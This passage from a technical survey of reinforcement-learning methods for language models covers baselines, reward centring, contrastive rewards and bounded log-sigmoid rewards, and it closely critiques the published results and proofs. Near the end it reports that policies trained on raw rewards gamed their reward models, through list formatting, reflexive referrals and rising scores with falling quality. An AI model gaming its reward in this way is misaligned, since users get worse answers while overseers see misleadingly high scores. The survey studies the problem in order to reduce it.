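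*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) includes this term in a full account of the loss. Positive rewards pull the policy towards a reward-weighted version of μ's good responses, and negative rewards push it away from the bad ones. This push has no limit because log π has no lower bound. In on-policy training, a discouraged response soon stops appearing, but in a stored dataset it keeps appearing, so the policy keeps moving away from it. The team trained Llama 3 8B on stored solutions to school mathematics problems, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most solutions were degenerate.

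Balancing the weights does not solve this. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that advantages which sum to zero can still contribute unequally to the loss when the policy assigns very different probabilities to the good and bad responses.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how low the baseline should be. Their algorithm, AsymRE, weights each stale response by r − b and makes no other correction. Write r̄ for μ's mean reward. If every response has its own logit, training uses exact averages and b is below r̄, the policy converges to

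π(y) = max(μ(y) · (r(y) − b) − τ, 0) / (r̄ − b),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any response whose numerator reaches zero disappears. Raising the baseline removes more responses, and once b equals r̄, usually only one remains. It is the response with the largest value of μ(y) · (r(y) − b), which favours a common good answer over a rare excellent one.

The earlier prompt shows the consequences, this time with every sample coming from the initial policy.

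| Baseline | Excellent (13) | Decent (11) | Poor (8) | Final mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 55.3% | 41.9% | 9.80 |
| 8 | 6.5% | 93.5% | 0% | 11.13 |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11 |
| 9.54 (μ's mean) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11 |

With a baseline of 0, training barely improves on the initial mean reward of 9.54. A baseline of 9 gives a much better policy but eliminates the excellent response, so sampling from the new policy cannot bring it back. With a baseline of 8, the ratio of excellent to decent responses grows by a factor of 5/3 with each round of sampling and training to convergence. The excellent response overtakes the decent one after seven rounds, compared with 20 for a baseline of 0.

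Arnal and colleagues prove that with a baseline below r̄, each such round leaves the mean reward at least as high as before. They also prove that repeated rounds reach the highest reward only if the baseline is low enough. With a baseline at or above r̄, the policy can end up worse than μ. They also trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on reasoning tasks, and conclude that a conservatively low baseline is the right strategy for off-policy training.

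For language models, Arnal and colleagues suggest setting the baseline for each prompt to the mean reward of the sampling policy μ, lowered by a chosen amount. A single constant would be below the mean on some prompts and above it on others. A stored reference reward can have a similar effect unintentionally. In the first batches it is close to μ's mean, though with few reference samples it will be too high on many prompts. As the sampling policy improves, its mean reward rises above the stored value by an amount that depends on how much the policy has improved on each prompt.

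The sign of the shift needs checking when comparing papers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the AsymRE baseline as the group mean plus a positive δ, and this higher baseline gives failures more weight.

### Correcting the samples instead

A low baseline protects the policy by giving less weight to failures, which may contain useful information. *Importance weighting* keeps that information by multiplying each response's weight by w = π(y) / μ(y). With exact ratios, the expected gradient is the on-policy one again, and the baseline affects only its noise. Minimising the variance as before gives

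b\* = E[w² · r · n] / E[w² · n],

where n is the squared gradient length and the averages are over μ's responses. For the two-response prompt, with equally likely stale samples, this is always 10.5, the initial policy's mean reward, however far training has moved the policy. That exact match depends on the responses being equally likely under μ.

Exact ratios are rarely practical because a response's ratio is a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 21,000. Le Roux and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 and apply it only to responses with negative weights, leaving positive weights unchanged. A failed response that the current policy is now very unlikely to produce then has almost no influence on training.

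With that protection, a high baseline worked better. The team built two sets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% correct answers and one with 50%, and varied the baseline to change correct answers' share of the total weight. In both sets, test accuracy peaked when this share was about 10–20% and dropped markedly when it exceeded 50%. A baseline equal to the dataset's mean reward always gives a share of 50%, so the best baselines were above the mean. In the set with 50% correct answers, where the mean reward was 0, a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8 gives a share of 10–20%.

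This appears to contradict Arnal and colleagues, but their algorithm doesn't use ratios to limit the damage from old failures. The best baseline depends on how else the algorithm protects the policy from such damage.

### The baseline at the optimum

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the average off-policy update is zero at the optimal policy only if the method uses either importance weights for whole responses, or both a KL penalty in the reward and a baseline that equals the optimal soft value V\* once the policy is optimal.

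The KL approach works because subtracting V\* makes every weight zero at the optimum, so it doesn't matter which policy produced the samples. V\* doesn't need to be computed in advance, because at the optimum it equals the average penalised return of a group of stale responses.

In the earlier example with a 20% initial success rate and β = 0.5, subtracting the stored mean reference reward instead gives every response a weight of 0.212 at the optimum. If all the samples come from the initial policy and the program makes no ratio correction, this weight pulls the policy back towards the initial one, and training settles at a success rate of about 53%, below the optimal 65%.

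Some pull towards the data can be useful. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times an ordinary supervised loss on μ's responses, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also notes. Cao and colleagues interpret this as *pessimism*, the offline RL practice of distrusting high value estimates for behaviour that is rare in the data. Their performance guarantee for the group mean alone requires data that cover every policy under consideration. Lowering the baseline lets the trained policy match any single policy that the data cover well, up to an error that shrinks with more data.

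The shift in the proof is small and shrinks as the number of prompts grows. For eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, δ is about 0.0044. The stored reference reward in the example was 0.212 too low, an error nearly 50 times as large, and more data would not reduce it. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which a real run may not do.

### A test with delayed samples

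In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) tested a version of AsymRE on Qwen3-8B-Base. They stored each batch of responses to mathematics problems and trained on it after a delay. Each step of delay was 16 parameter updates, so with a two-step delay the policy was 32 to 47 updates ahead of its samples. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

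| Delay | GRPO | AsymRE version | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 57.8 | not reported | 59.3 |
| 2 steps | 46.4 | 48.4 | 59.4 |
| 4 steps | 47.0 | 47.2 | 58.3 |

Stale samples lowered GRPO's score by about 11 points, and lowering the baseline recovered at most two of them. At a delay of two steps, the lower baseline raised the score on the MATH500 benchmark from 70.2 to 79.2 but reduced the score on AMC23 from 63.3 to 58.8. Lei and colleagues' own method, which uses probability ratios to give less weight to tokens that follow an unlikely passage, avoided almost all of the loss.

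The test provides only limited evidence about AsymRE. The team was comparing it with its own competing method and tried only one setting, which placed the baseline halfway between the group's mean and its lowest reward. If half the responses are correct, that moves the baseline from 0.5 to 0.25. The team also divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation and used no KL penalty, so Cao and colleagues' guarantee does not apply.

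### Why the same low baseline can help or harm

In both settings, a low baseline makes the policy imitate its samples. Fresh samples come from the current policy, so a response favoured by chance becomes more likely, appears more often and receives more reinforcement. Stored samples come from an older version of the policy, and imitating them does not change how often each response appears in the data. The policy therefore stays near the older distribution, which still includes alternative responses.

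High baselines reverse the pattern. They push the policy away from more responses, which is self-limiting with fresh samples because those responses stop appearing. Stored samples still contain them, so without a ratio correction the policy can keep moving away from them until its output degenerates.

Another difference is that Chung and colleagues study random variation in individual samples, whereas Arnal and colleagues' theorems assume exact averages over μ. A finite batch may be missing a rare excellent response, and a low baseline then reinforces everything except that response. The protection that stale samples provide also lasts only until the next batch. Each new batch is drawn from the updated policy, so the responses it now favors influence its next updates. Stale samples slow the feedback that commits the policy to certain responses, but they don't end it.

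## Experiments with plain subtraction of the initial policy's reward

In 2024, two studies tested subtracting the initial policy's reward on each prompt in PPO runs with reward models trained on human preferences. Shen and colleagues reported large gains, but Wang and colleagues reported none. Both studies used a KL penalty and trained on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, so neither the algorithm nor the task explains the disagreement.

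### Contrastive rewards

Shen and colleagues run PPO on each response's score minus the mean score of k stored SFT responses to the same prompt, and call this centred reward a *contrastive reward*. In the main experiments, k was 5, β was 0.05, and the policy and reward model both started from Llama 7B.

The team trained policies with plain subtraction on three preference datasets: 161,000 dialogues from Anthropic, 117,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, and 95,000 pairs from a safety dataset released by Peking University (PKU). They compared them with the SFT model, direct preference optimisation and ordinary PPO, but only the comparison with PPO tests the effect of the subtraction.

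GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. If its verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie, and three people then voted on it. Two public reward models not used in training, UltraRM and PairRM, evaluated larger samples. The table shows the contrastive policy's results against PPO, in per cent.

| Task | GPT-4 plus human votes (win / tie / loss) | GPT-4 alone (win / tie / loss) | UltraRM win rate | PairRM win rate |
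|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmless | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 | 54.4 (both Anthropic tasks) | 77.2 (both Anthropic tasks) |
| Anthropic, helpful | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 | | |
| Reddit summaries | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| PKU safety | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 | 51.8 | 76.3 |

Shen and colleagues summarise the human evaluation results as a margin (wins minus losses) of about 20%. They used 100 prompts for each of the first three tasks, so each task's margin has a standard error of 7 to 9 points. The margins on those tasks are roughly two to three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 6-point margin on the PKU data would be within sampling error even with 300 prompts.

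The UltraRM evaluation used 500 prompts from each dialogue dataset and 200 for the summaries. The 54.4% win rate on dialogue is about two standard errors above an even split, and the 51.8% win rate is less than one standard error above it. Only the summaries show a clear win by this measure.

The two columns of GPT-4 verdicts are not independent evidence, because the human-assisted score keeps every GPT-4 verdict that stayed the same after the swap. Some of the agreement that Shen and colleagues point out is therefore guaranteed.

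Oddly, PairRM preferred the contrastive policy to PPO more often than to the SFT model on all three datasets. On the Anthropic dialogues, for example, the rates were 77.2% and 71.8%. This suggests that PairRM rated PPO's responses below those of the SFT model PPO started from. If those ratings were accurate, the contrastive policy was being compared with a PPO run that had made the model worse. UltraRM showed the opposite pattern, preferring the contrastive policy to the SFT model 74.8% of the time and to PPO only 54.4%.

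For the benchmark tests, the team started from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The contrastive policy scored 6.90 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 6.88 for PPO and 6.83 for the starting model. It did better than PPO on one of the two component scores and worse on the other. The gap was wider on RED-EVAL, which measures how often adversarial prompts get a harmful answer. On average, the attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against the contrastive policy and 11.6% of the time against PPO.

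### Entries that disagree

Several of these numbers conflict with others in the same paper. The helpfulness result against PPO, 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0, is identical to the summarisation result against direct preference optimisation, and looks like a copying error. A second table gives 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 for what should be the same helpfulness comparison, which would reduce the lead from 23 points to 18.5.

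The human-assisted percentages for summaries add up to 103. UltraRM's win rate on summaries is 74.0% in the main results but 80.0% in the table that varies k, where 74.0% is the result for k = 1. But the contrastive policy's average reward in the main results, 6.824, is the value for k = 5.

One result against the SFT model is also hard to believe. On summaries, GPT-4 alone gave the contrastive policy 61 wins, 36 ties and 3 losses. After the human votes, it had 61 wins, 7 ties and 32 losses. If these figures are right, people resolved 29 ties, all in favor of the SFT model, which GPT-4 had preferred only three times.

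None of these errors reverses the overall finding, but they matter when the evidence rests on about 100 prompts per task.

### One, three or five reference samples

Shen and colleagues also varied k, with the results below. Each figure is again a comparison with ordinary PPO.

| k | Human-assisted lead, harmless | Human-assisted lead, helpful | Human-assisted lead, summaries | UltraRM, Anthropic | UltraRM, summaries | UltraRM, PKU |
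|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 49.2% | 74.0% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 52.4% | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 54.4% | 80.0% | 51.8% |

The contrastive policy's leads in the summary, 3 points at k = 1 and 15 points at k = 3, may actually be deficits. For k = 1, the paper prints 42.0 / 13.0 / 45.0 under the heading "Win / Lose / Tie", but the other rows make sense only if the order is win, tie, loss. In that order, the policy lost by 3 points at k = 1 and by 15 at k = 3. The accompanying text describes an improvement at k = 3, so the wins and losses in these rows are probably swapped.

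If v is the variance of rewards within a prompt, the earlier formula gives the centred reward a variance of 2v for k = 1, 1.33v for k = 3 and 1.2v for k = 5, so most of the benefit should appear by k = 3. UltraRM's average rewards fit this reasonably well, rising between k = 1 and k = 3 on all three datasets, then falling slightly at k = 5. A single sample also brought no measurable gain on the Anthropic dialogues, as we would expect if the offsets between prompts were small there.

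Fu and colleagues later found that one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. Their method also bounds the centred reward, which limits how much a noisy reference can distort an update, so their finding is compatible with the earlier one.

### Low-scoring prompts

Shen and colleagues also split the prompts by the SFT model's average score and measured how much the reward rose during PPO. They found that the contrastive policy's gains tended to be larger on the low-scoring prompts, and concluded that the method helps most on difficult prompts.

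That conclusion assumes that the SFT model answers low-scoring prompts badly. A prompt may instead score low because of its prompt offset, which preference data do not determine. The researchers could have checked this by having people rate the SFT responses in each group.

Some later evidence supports their reading. *Poolwise* (2026) used reward scores to choose the best responses across many prompts. Subtracting a reference score did not change how responses to the same prompt ranked against each other, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the 454 chosen responses. The new responses had average helpfulness ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the ones they replaced. The raw scores apparently contained information about which prompts had good answers, even though the training loss does not require it.

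A PPO policy does not affect which prompts it receives, so discarding this information does not bias its updates. The result matters more to people who filter training data by centred scores.

### The rescaling factor

Shen and colleagues did not train on the plain difference. Their PPO code originally divided rewards by a running standard deviation. They found that this deviation kept growing, which shrank the rewards and slowed learning, so they removed the division. It is unclear whether they also removed it from the PPO run used for comparison. If they did not, removing the division could by itself explain some of the gain.

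They then argued that subtracting from the reward is comparable to lowering the learning rate, and compensated by multiplying the centred reward by

s = running mean of the raw reward / running mean of the centred reward.

Subtracting the initial policy's reward lowers the average reward but doesn't change the differences between responses, which the policy learns from. Multiplying the reward by a factor s > 1 enlarges those differences. It also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, so a KL coefficient of β acts like β/s on the original scale.

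At the start of training, the denominator of s is close to zero. Suppose the raw rewards average 5 and have a standard deviation of 2 within each prompt. In a first batch of 64 prompts, with five reference samples each, the average centred reward would typically be about 0.27 above or below zero. s would then be equally likely to be about 18 or −18.

A negative factor reverses the sign of the rewards, so training penalises good responses. The factor would also stay negative, because training on reversed rewards lowers the centred average further below zero while the raw average stays positive for some time. The published runs evidently avoided this, so the code probably had a safeguard that the paper does not describe, such as a minimum value for the denominator.

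Once the policy improves, the factor s stabilizes but still depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If the initial average is m and the policy has improved by Δ, then s = (m + Δ)/Δ = 1 + m/Δ. The table assumes the running means are up to date.

| Improvement Δ | s if m = 5 | Effective β if m = 5 | s if m = 0 | s if m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.001 | 1 | −49 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.005 | 1 | −9 |
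| 1 | 6 | 0.008 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1 | −1.5 |

Adding a constant to every raw reward doesn't affect the centred reward, but it changes s from one column to another. The arbitrary offset that the procedure was meant to remove therefore returns as a multiplier. With m = 5, the KL penalty has almost no effect at first and grows stronger as the policy improves, while the critic must track a target whose scale is shrinking.

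A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the SFT model, which usually raises the reward and may raise or lower judged quality. Shen and colleagues tested only one β and do not report how far either policy moved, so their results don't rule out that a PPO run with β = 0.01 would have done as well as the contrastive run with β = 0.05.

The test of k, the number of reference samples, gives some evidence that rescaling is not the whole explanation. The rescaling factor is an average over many prompts, so it should be similar for k = 1 and k = 5. Yet with k = 1, the contrastive policy was no better than PPO on the Anthropic dialogues, according to UltraRM. If the weaker penalty alone could produce a gain on these dialogues, it should have done so at k = 1, unless noise from the single sample cancelled it.

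### The discount factor

Shen and colleagues list their PPO settings as λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, whereas PPO for language models commonly uses γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. They may have swapped the symbols.

If the experiments used a γ below 1, the subtraction changed the objective. With γ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later counts for 0.6% of its value, so positive raw rewards would give the policy a strong incentive to end its responses early.

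If the symbols were swapped, the incentive lasts only until the critic learns the offset. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, and its learning rate was only three times the policy's, compared with 10 to 17 times in the recipes discussed earlier. It would therefore have taken longer to correct any mismatch between its predictions and the rewards. Subtraction could have removed such a mismatch or created one. Response lengths would help distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report them.

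### A theorem about noisy rewards

Shen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the gains. They consider a reward r of 0 or 1 that sometimes differs from the true quality r\*, which is also 0 or 1. For a given prompt, c₀ is the probability that a bad response gets a reward of 1, and c₁ is the probability that a good response gets 0. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a single reference response with reward r_base:

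E[r − r_base] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(r ≠ r_base) · (2P(r\* = 1) − 1).

They interpret the first factor as a penalty on uncertainty. When the reward model makes many errors on a prompt, 1 − c₀ − c₁ is small, so that prompt has less influence on training.

At the first update, the policy is still the SFT model, so the response and the reference come from the same distribution and the left side must be zero. Suppose 80% of responses are good and both error rates are 10%. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and two independent rewards differ with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.385. The right side is then 0.8 × 0.385 × 0.6 ≈ 0.185, so the theorem fails even though the example meets its stated condition that r and r_base are independent given r\*.

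The proof works because it makes the stronger assumption that r and r_base are equally likely to agree for good and bad responses. In the example, however, they agree 69% of the time when the response is good and 31% when it is bad. The proof also assumes that knowing whether they agree gives no further information about r. Together, these assumptions describe a reference reward made by copying the response's own reward and randomly flipping it. That reference reward would depend on the response being scored, so it would not be a baseline.

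The proof also mistakenly swaps c₀ and c₁ in the terms where the two rewards differ. This swap did not make the theorem fail in the example, because the two error rates were equal there.

With a reference sampled independently, the correct relation is simpler. Let p be the current policy's probability of a good response and p₀ the SFT model's. If the error rates are the same for both,

E[r] = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) · p, so E[r − r_base] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · (p − p₀).

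The uncertainty factor is present with or without the subtraction. Without a baseline, the gradient of the expected reward is (1 − c₀ − c₁) · ∇p, where c₀ and c₁ are the error rates, and subtracting a constant does not change it. A prompt with error rates of 40% therefore has a quarter of the influence of one with error rates of 10%.

The theorem also fits the experiments poorly. Shen and colleagues say its last factor gives less weight to difficult prompts, but they found the largest gains on those prompts.

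### The ablation that found no effect

Wang and colleagues developed a method that centres the reward and then passes it through a log-sigmoid. They tested each step separately on the helpfulness half of the Anthropic data to find out which one mattered. Centring alone performed the same as the raw reward because, they argue, subtraction leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and the reward model had 220 million parameters. Training ran for 20,000 steps with 32 responses per batch, which the team found was enough for every run to converge. For the raw reward, they trained policies at eight values of β, from about 0.09 to 0.29. Their comparisons account for how far each policy had moved from the SFT model, so a method can't look better simply by moving further, as it could in a test at one β.

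The ablation tests subtraction of the initial policy's mean reward less thoroughly, because its reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores rather than their mean. The team estimated this percentile by training one model to predict each prompt's mean score and another to predict its standard deviation, then adding about one standard deviation to the mean.

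Subtracting the 85th-percentile score removes the prompt offset, but that score is too high to minimise noise. If scores are normally distributed with variance v, the 85th percentile is 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. The average squared centred reward at the start of training is therefore v + 1.04²v ≈ 2.08v, compared with 2v when the mean is estimated from one sample. Prediction errors would add a little more. Without a critic, the ablation would have about as much noise as Shen and colleagues' run with k = 1.

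At k = 1, the two studies' results are nearly the same. Shen and colleagues' human-assisted lead on helpfulness was 2.9 points, well within sampling error. The comparison is imperfect because the error from using the 85th percentile is similar across prompts, so a critic can learn it quickly, while the error from a single sample varies by prompt. A reference at the true mean might have helped Wang and colleagues more than the one they used.

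Training to convergence can also hide an effect. Even if subtraction makes learning faster or steadier early on, runs with and without it may perform equally well after 640,000 responses. The ablation is good evidence that centring didn't improve the final policy in this setting, but it is weaker evidence about stability, and it used only one task.

### Reward models that learn the prompt's average

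Two other studies remove a prompt-level term that the reward model learns, so they need no stored samples. Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) did this in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* because their reward model gave code-generation answers noticeably different scores from answers to ordinary questions. They feared that the policy would carry the style of one task over to the other.

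Their *Advantage Model* estimates the expected reward for each prompt and subtracts it inside the reward model. The usual preference loss can't tell whether this has worked, because any constant cancels. They therefore added a second loss,

−log σ(2.5 − a(x, y⁺)) − log σ(2.5 + a(x, y⁻)),

where a is the centred score. It penalises preferred responses that score well above 2.5 and rejected ones that score well below −2.5.

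This loss fixes the offset. For a pair with a gap of 2, the loss is about 0.4 if the scores are 1 and −1, but 8.5 if they are 11 and 9. It also limits the gap, which would keep growing under the preference loss alone if labellers always preferred one response and the model could set the pair's scores freely. Under the same conditions, the combined loss is lowest at a gap of 1.67, which corresponds to a preference probability of only 84%. The Advantage Model therefore both centres and compresses the reward, and the compression makes a given KL penalty stronger.

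Peng and colleagues trained a 176-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps and used GPT-4 to compare it with the SFT model. With an ordinary reward model, PPO won 12.7% of comparisons and lost 12.6%. With the Advantage Model, it won 14.9% and lost 10.4%. Normalising the ordinary rewards with a moving average did not prevent instability, which is what we would expect if differences between prompts were the problem.

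A second test set contained examples from the supervised data, to check for forgetting. The ordinary run won 16.9%, lost 29.3% and tied 54%, while the Advantage Model run won 9.7%, lost 8.4% and tied 82%. The policy seems to have changed less overall in the Advantage Model run, and a compressed reward would have that effect even without centring.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose *Prompt Bias Calibration* in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that when training responses to a prompt all share a format, the reward model's offset comes to depend partly on the format. The model may then score a technical article above an advertisement even when the prompt asks for an advertisement. They add an output C to the reward model, read at the last token of the prompt, and a loss term that penalises the squared distance between C and each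 response's reward. PPO trains on the reward minus C.

One of their examples shows that the method does more than subtract. For a prompt asking for an advertising phrase, the ordinary reward model scored a technical article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15. After calibration, the advertisement scored higher, at −4.19 against −5.76 for the article. Subtracting the same number from both scores can't reverse their order, so the extra loss term must have changed the reward model itself.

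In training that started from Llama-2-7b, calibration had mixed results. It raised the score on the reading benchmark DROP from 29.5 to 31.6 and on TruthfulQA from 36.6 to 38.5. It made no difference on the knowledge test MMLU, and it lowered the scores on BIG-Bench Hard from 31.7 to 31.0 and on MT-Bench from 3.09 to 2.98. The calibrated reward model was also less accurate on ordinary chat comparisons, at 74.0% compared with 89.7% without calibration. A version that also corrected for response length reached 3.67 on MT-Bench, but it changed the reward model further.

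Neither study tested its new reward model without the subtraction. Their results are consistent with a benefit from removing prompt offsets, but the changes to the reward model could explain them equally well. Wang, Shi and colleagues also cite contrastive rewards as proof that subtracting the prompt term penalises uncertainty and improves robustness. That argument relies on claims that the faulty theorem was meant to support.

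### An experiment that would settle it

The most important difference between the two 2024 studies is the change in the KL balance. Shen and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that could be large, while Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested centring alone and accounted for KL distance. The choice of reference is the next most important difference, since a mean of five samples is a better baseline than an 85th percentile. The data may also matter, because Shen and colleagues mixed helpful and harmless dialogues in one run, which probably created larger offsets between prompts than helpful dialogues alone. Their critic's learning rate was 3 times the policy's, compared with 8 times in the ablation, so the critic learned more slowly relative to the policy and would have left more for a fixed baseline to remove.

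A decisive experiment would use one policy, one reward model and one version of PPO, with four kinds of run:

| | No rescaling | Rescaling by s |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | ordinary PPO | raw reward times the recorded factors |
| Centred reward | plain subtraction | Shen and colleagues' method |

The researchers would record the sequence of scaling factors from the bottom-right run and apply it to the raw reward. They would repeat each kind of run with several random seeds and values of β, and judges would compare policies at equal KL divergence. If rescaling explains the gains, the two runs on the right should do equally well, and their advantage should shrink or vanish at equal KL. If subtraction explains them, both centred runs should beat their raw counterparts. Measuring quality throughout training would show whether any advantage was only temporary.

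The same design could test the proposed cause directly. Before training, the researchers could add a random constant to all the rewards for each prompt, with a standard deviation of 0, 2 or 10 across prompts, and start every critic at zero. The stored reference scores would include the same constants, so plain subtraction would give identical rewards in all three cases. Runs on raw rewards would get noisier as the constants grew. If those runs did not also become less stable or end with worse policies, then the critic and the batch size already handle prompt offsets, and subtracting the initial policy's reward would help little.

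## Experiments that centre the reward and then bound it

Subtracting a reference reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the RL algorithm uses the difference as it is. Some methods first pass the difference through a curve that flattens at high values, so a response far above the reference gets little more reward than one moderately above it. The reference then determines which part of the curve a prompt's responses fall on, which can change which policy is optimal.

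For the prompt whose two equally likely responses score 11 and 10, the table shows how often the optimal policy chooses the better response under three references, with β = 0.5.

| Reward the RL algorithm receives | Reference 0 | Reference 10.5 | Reference 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Log-sigmoid of the difference, log σ(r − r_ref) | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Sigmoid of the difference, σ(r − r_ref) | 50% | 62% | 50% |

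With a reference of 0, both responses score so far above it that the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid each give them almost the same value. With a reference of 20, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and behaves like the raw reward, while the sigmoid again barely separates the responses because both score far below the reference.

A group baseline does not cancel this effect, because shifting rewards before bounding them changes the gaps between the bounded rewards, and a group baseline preserves those gaps.

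### From "better than a reference" to a log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues derive their curve from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a reference response, and they want the trained policy to produce what the initial policy would produce on the condition that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that target is

π_target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

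At β = 1, this is exactly the conditional distribution. Smaller values of β are stricter. At β = 0.1, for example, the exponent is 10, as if a response had to win ten independent comparisons with the reference.

RL with a KL penalty has the optimal policy π₀ · exp(u/β), up to normalisation, for any reward u. The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of P(good), and under the Bradley–Terry model P(good) is σ(r − r_ref). The reward to train on is therefore

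u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

In their example, people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. The raw rewards of the two responses differ by 2.31. At β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the other by e^2.31, or about 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The contrast grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, which is within the range Wang and colleagues used for both kinds of reward, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish two such responses. If it can't, the larger shift mostly amplifies the model's errors.

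The transformation changes little for poor responses. At β = 1, improving from a 1% chance of beating the reference to a 10% chance multiplies the odds by 11 with raw rewards and by 10 with transformed rewards.

This shape also explains why Wang and colleagues set the reference for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores. The incentive to improve fades above the reference, so they wanted it to represent a good response that the policy could plausibly reach, in a range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. Suppose a prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. An average response from the initial policy is then about 2.1 points below the reference, where the curve's slope is 0.89. Three points above the reference, the slope is 0.05. Training therefore starts almost as it would with raw rewards, and the incentive to improve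 on each prompt weakens once the policy does well on it.

### The curve without the reference

At every KL distance that Wang and colleagues compared, policies trained on the transformed reward beat the SFT model more often than those trained on raw rewards, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM-2 judge. Scores for the transformed-reward policies also varied less, with fewer very low or suspiciously high ones. Raw-reward policies learned to format answers as lists and to tell users to see a therapist or a lawyer, habits that the reward model scored highly, and the transformation reduced both.

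In the ablation, centring alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid alone, applied to uncentred scores, did worse than the raw reward. Prompts A and B from the first worked example show how that can happen. The responses to A score 11 and 9, and those to B score 1 and −1. Without centring, the log-sigmoid shrinks the gap on A from 2 to about 0.0001, while the gap on B becomes 1. The incentive to improve on B is then over 9,000 times the incentive to improve on A, purely because of the prompt offset. Subtracting the initial policy's mean first gives both prompts a gap of 1.

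Removing the reference reward while keeping the curve made the policy worse, which is better evidence that a reference can affect final quality than the experiments on plain subtraction provide. The benefit comes from putting each prompt on a useful part of the curve and has little to do with gradient noise. But the ablation doesn't show that every prompt needs its own reference. Wang and colleagues tested no constant other than zero, and a single constant for the whole dataset might have placed the curve well enough if the offsets were modest.

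### Adding several rewards together

The log-sigmoid is also useful when a policy should satisfy several reward models at once. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent given the prompt and response, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that the response is good in every respect.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses. One beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while the other beats it 45% and 99% of the time. The raw centred rewards add up to 4.39 for both, so the second response's high harmlessness score fully makes up for its low helpfulness score. With transformed rewards, the comparison depends on the product of the two win rates, which is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. Training at β = 1 then favours the first response by a factor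 of 1.8.

The reference rewards set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of weights. With a lower helpfulness reference, responses reach it sooner, leaving more of the incentive for harmlessness. For RL training, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the SFT model's rewards and the harmlessness reference at the median.

They also tried the combined reward without RL, by drawing up to 191 responses from the SFT model and keeping the best. The transformed sum picked a response that beat the SFT median on both properties more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards did. This involved no training, so training stability cannot explain the gain. With a single reward model, an increasing curve would not have changed which response ranked first, so the gain must come from how the curve and the references trade one reward off against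 the other.

With RL, the transformed sum also did better at small KL distances. At large distances, the gap widened considerably as the raw-reward policies began to hack the reward models, with their reward scores rising while their judged quality fell.

### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues first posted their method, *Preference as Reward*, in 2025 and have revised it since. It drops the logarithm. The policy trains on

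(1/M) · [σ(r − r_ref,1) + … + σ(r − r_ref,M)],

where the references are the scores of M responses from the SFT model. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the response to one from the initial policy. It lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 when training begins.

Two principles guided the design: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise fastest where training starts and then flatten out.

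In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback preference dataset, with ten references per prompt. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy with the SFT model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below are for policies trained for one epoch and are adjusted for response length.

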